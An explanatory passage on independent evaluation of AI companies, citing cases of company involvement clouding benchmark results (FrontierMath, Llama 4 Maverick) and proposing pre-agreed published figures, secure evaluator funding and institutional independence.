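Sarma and colleagues give two examples of how a company's involvement can undermine a measurement. OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its model's score. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted to a public ranking was specially tuned and differed considerably from the one people could download. Neither case proves that the scores were wrong, but in both cases outsiders lacked information they needed to interpret the results.

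Evaluators with access can check claims against the original records and ask staff about anything that looks odd. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic show that this is possible, but other researchers can't reproduce the main conclusions because of Anthropic's redactions. In future reviews, the evaluator and the company could reduce this problem by agreeing, before the review begins, on a list of totals to publish. The company then couldn't withhold a figure because it disliked the result. Using the same list at several companies would allow comparisons, and a second team with the same access could check the first team's judgement.

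The evaluators also need secure funding and continued access, since a company that can end the arrangement at any time can influence what they write. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose future they predict, and that several kinds of institution, including universities and governments, share the work. An evaluator would then be less likely to soften a conclusion for fear of losing its only source of data.

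Much of this work may take too long. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if AGI arrives within a few years, AI development would overtake most of their research agenda. Companies could begin with the totals they already record for staff, compute and research spending. But new experiments with research teams would take months to design and run, and modellers would then need several more quarters to find out whether their predictions had improved.
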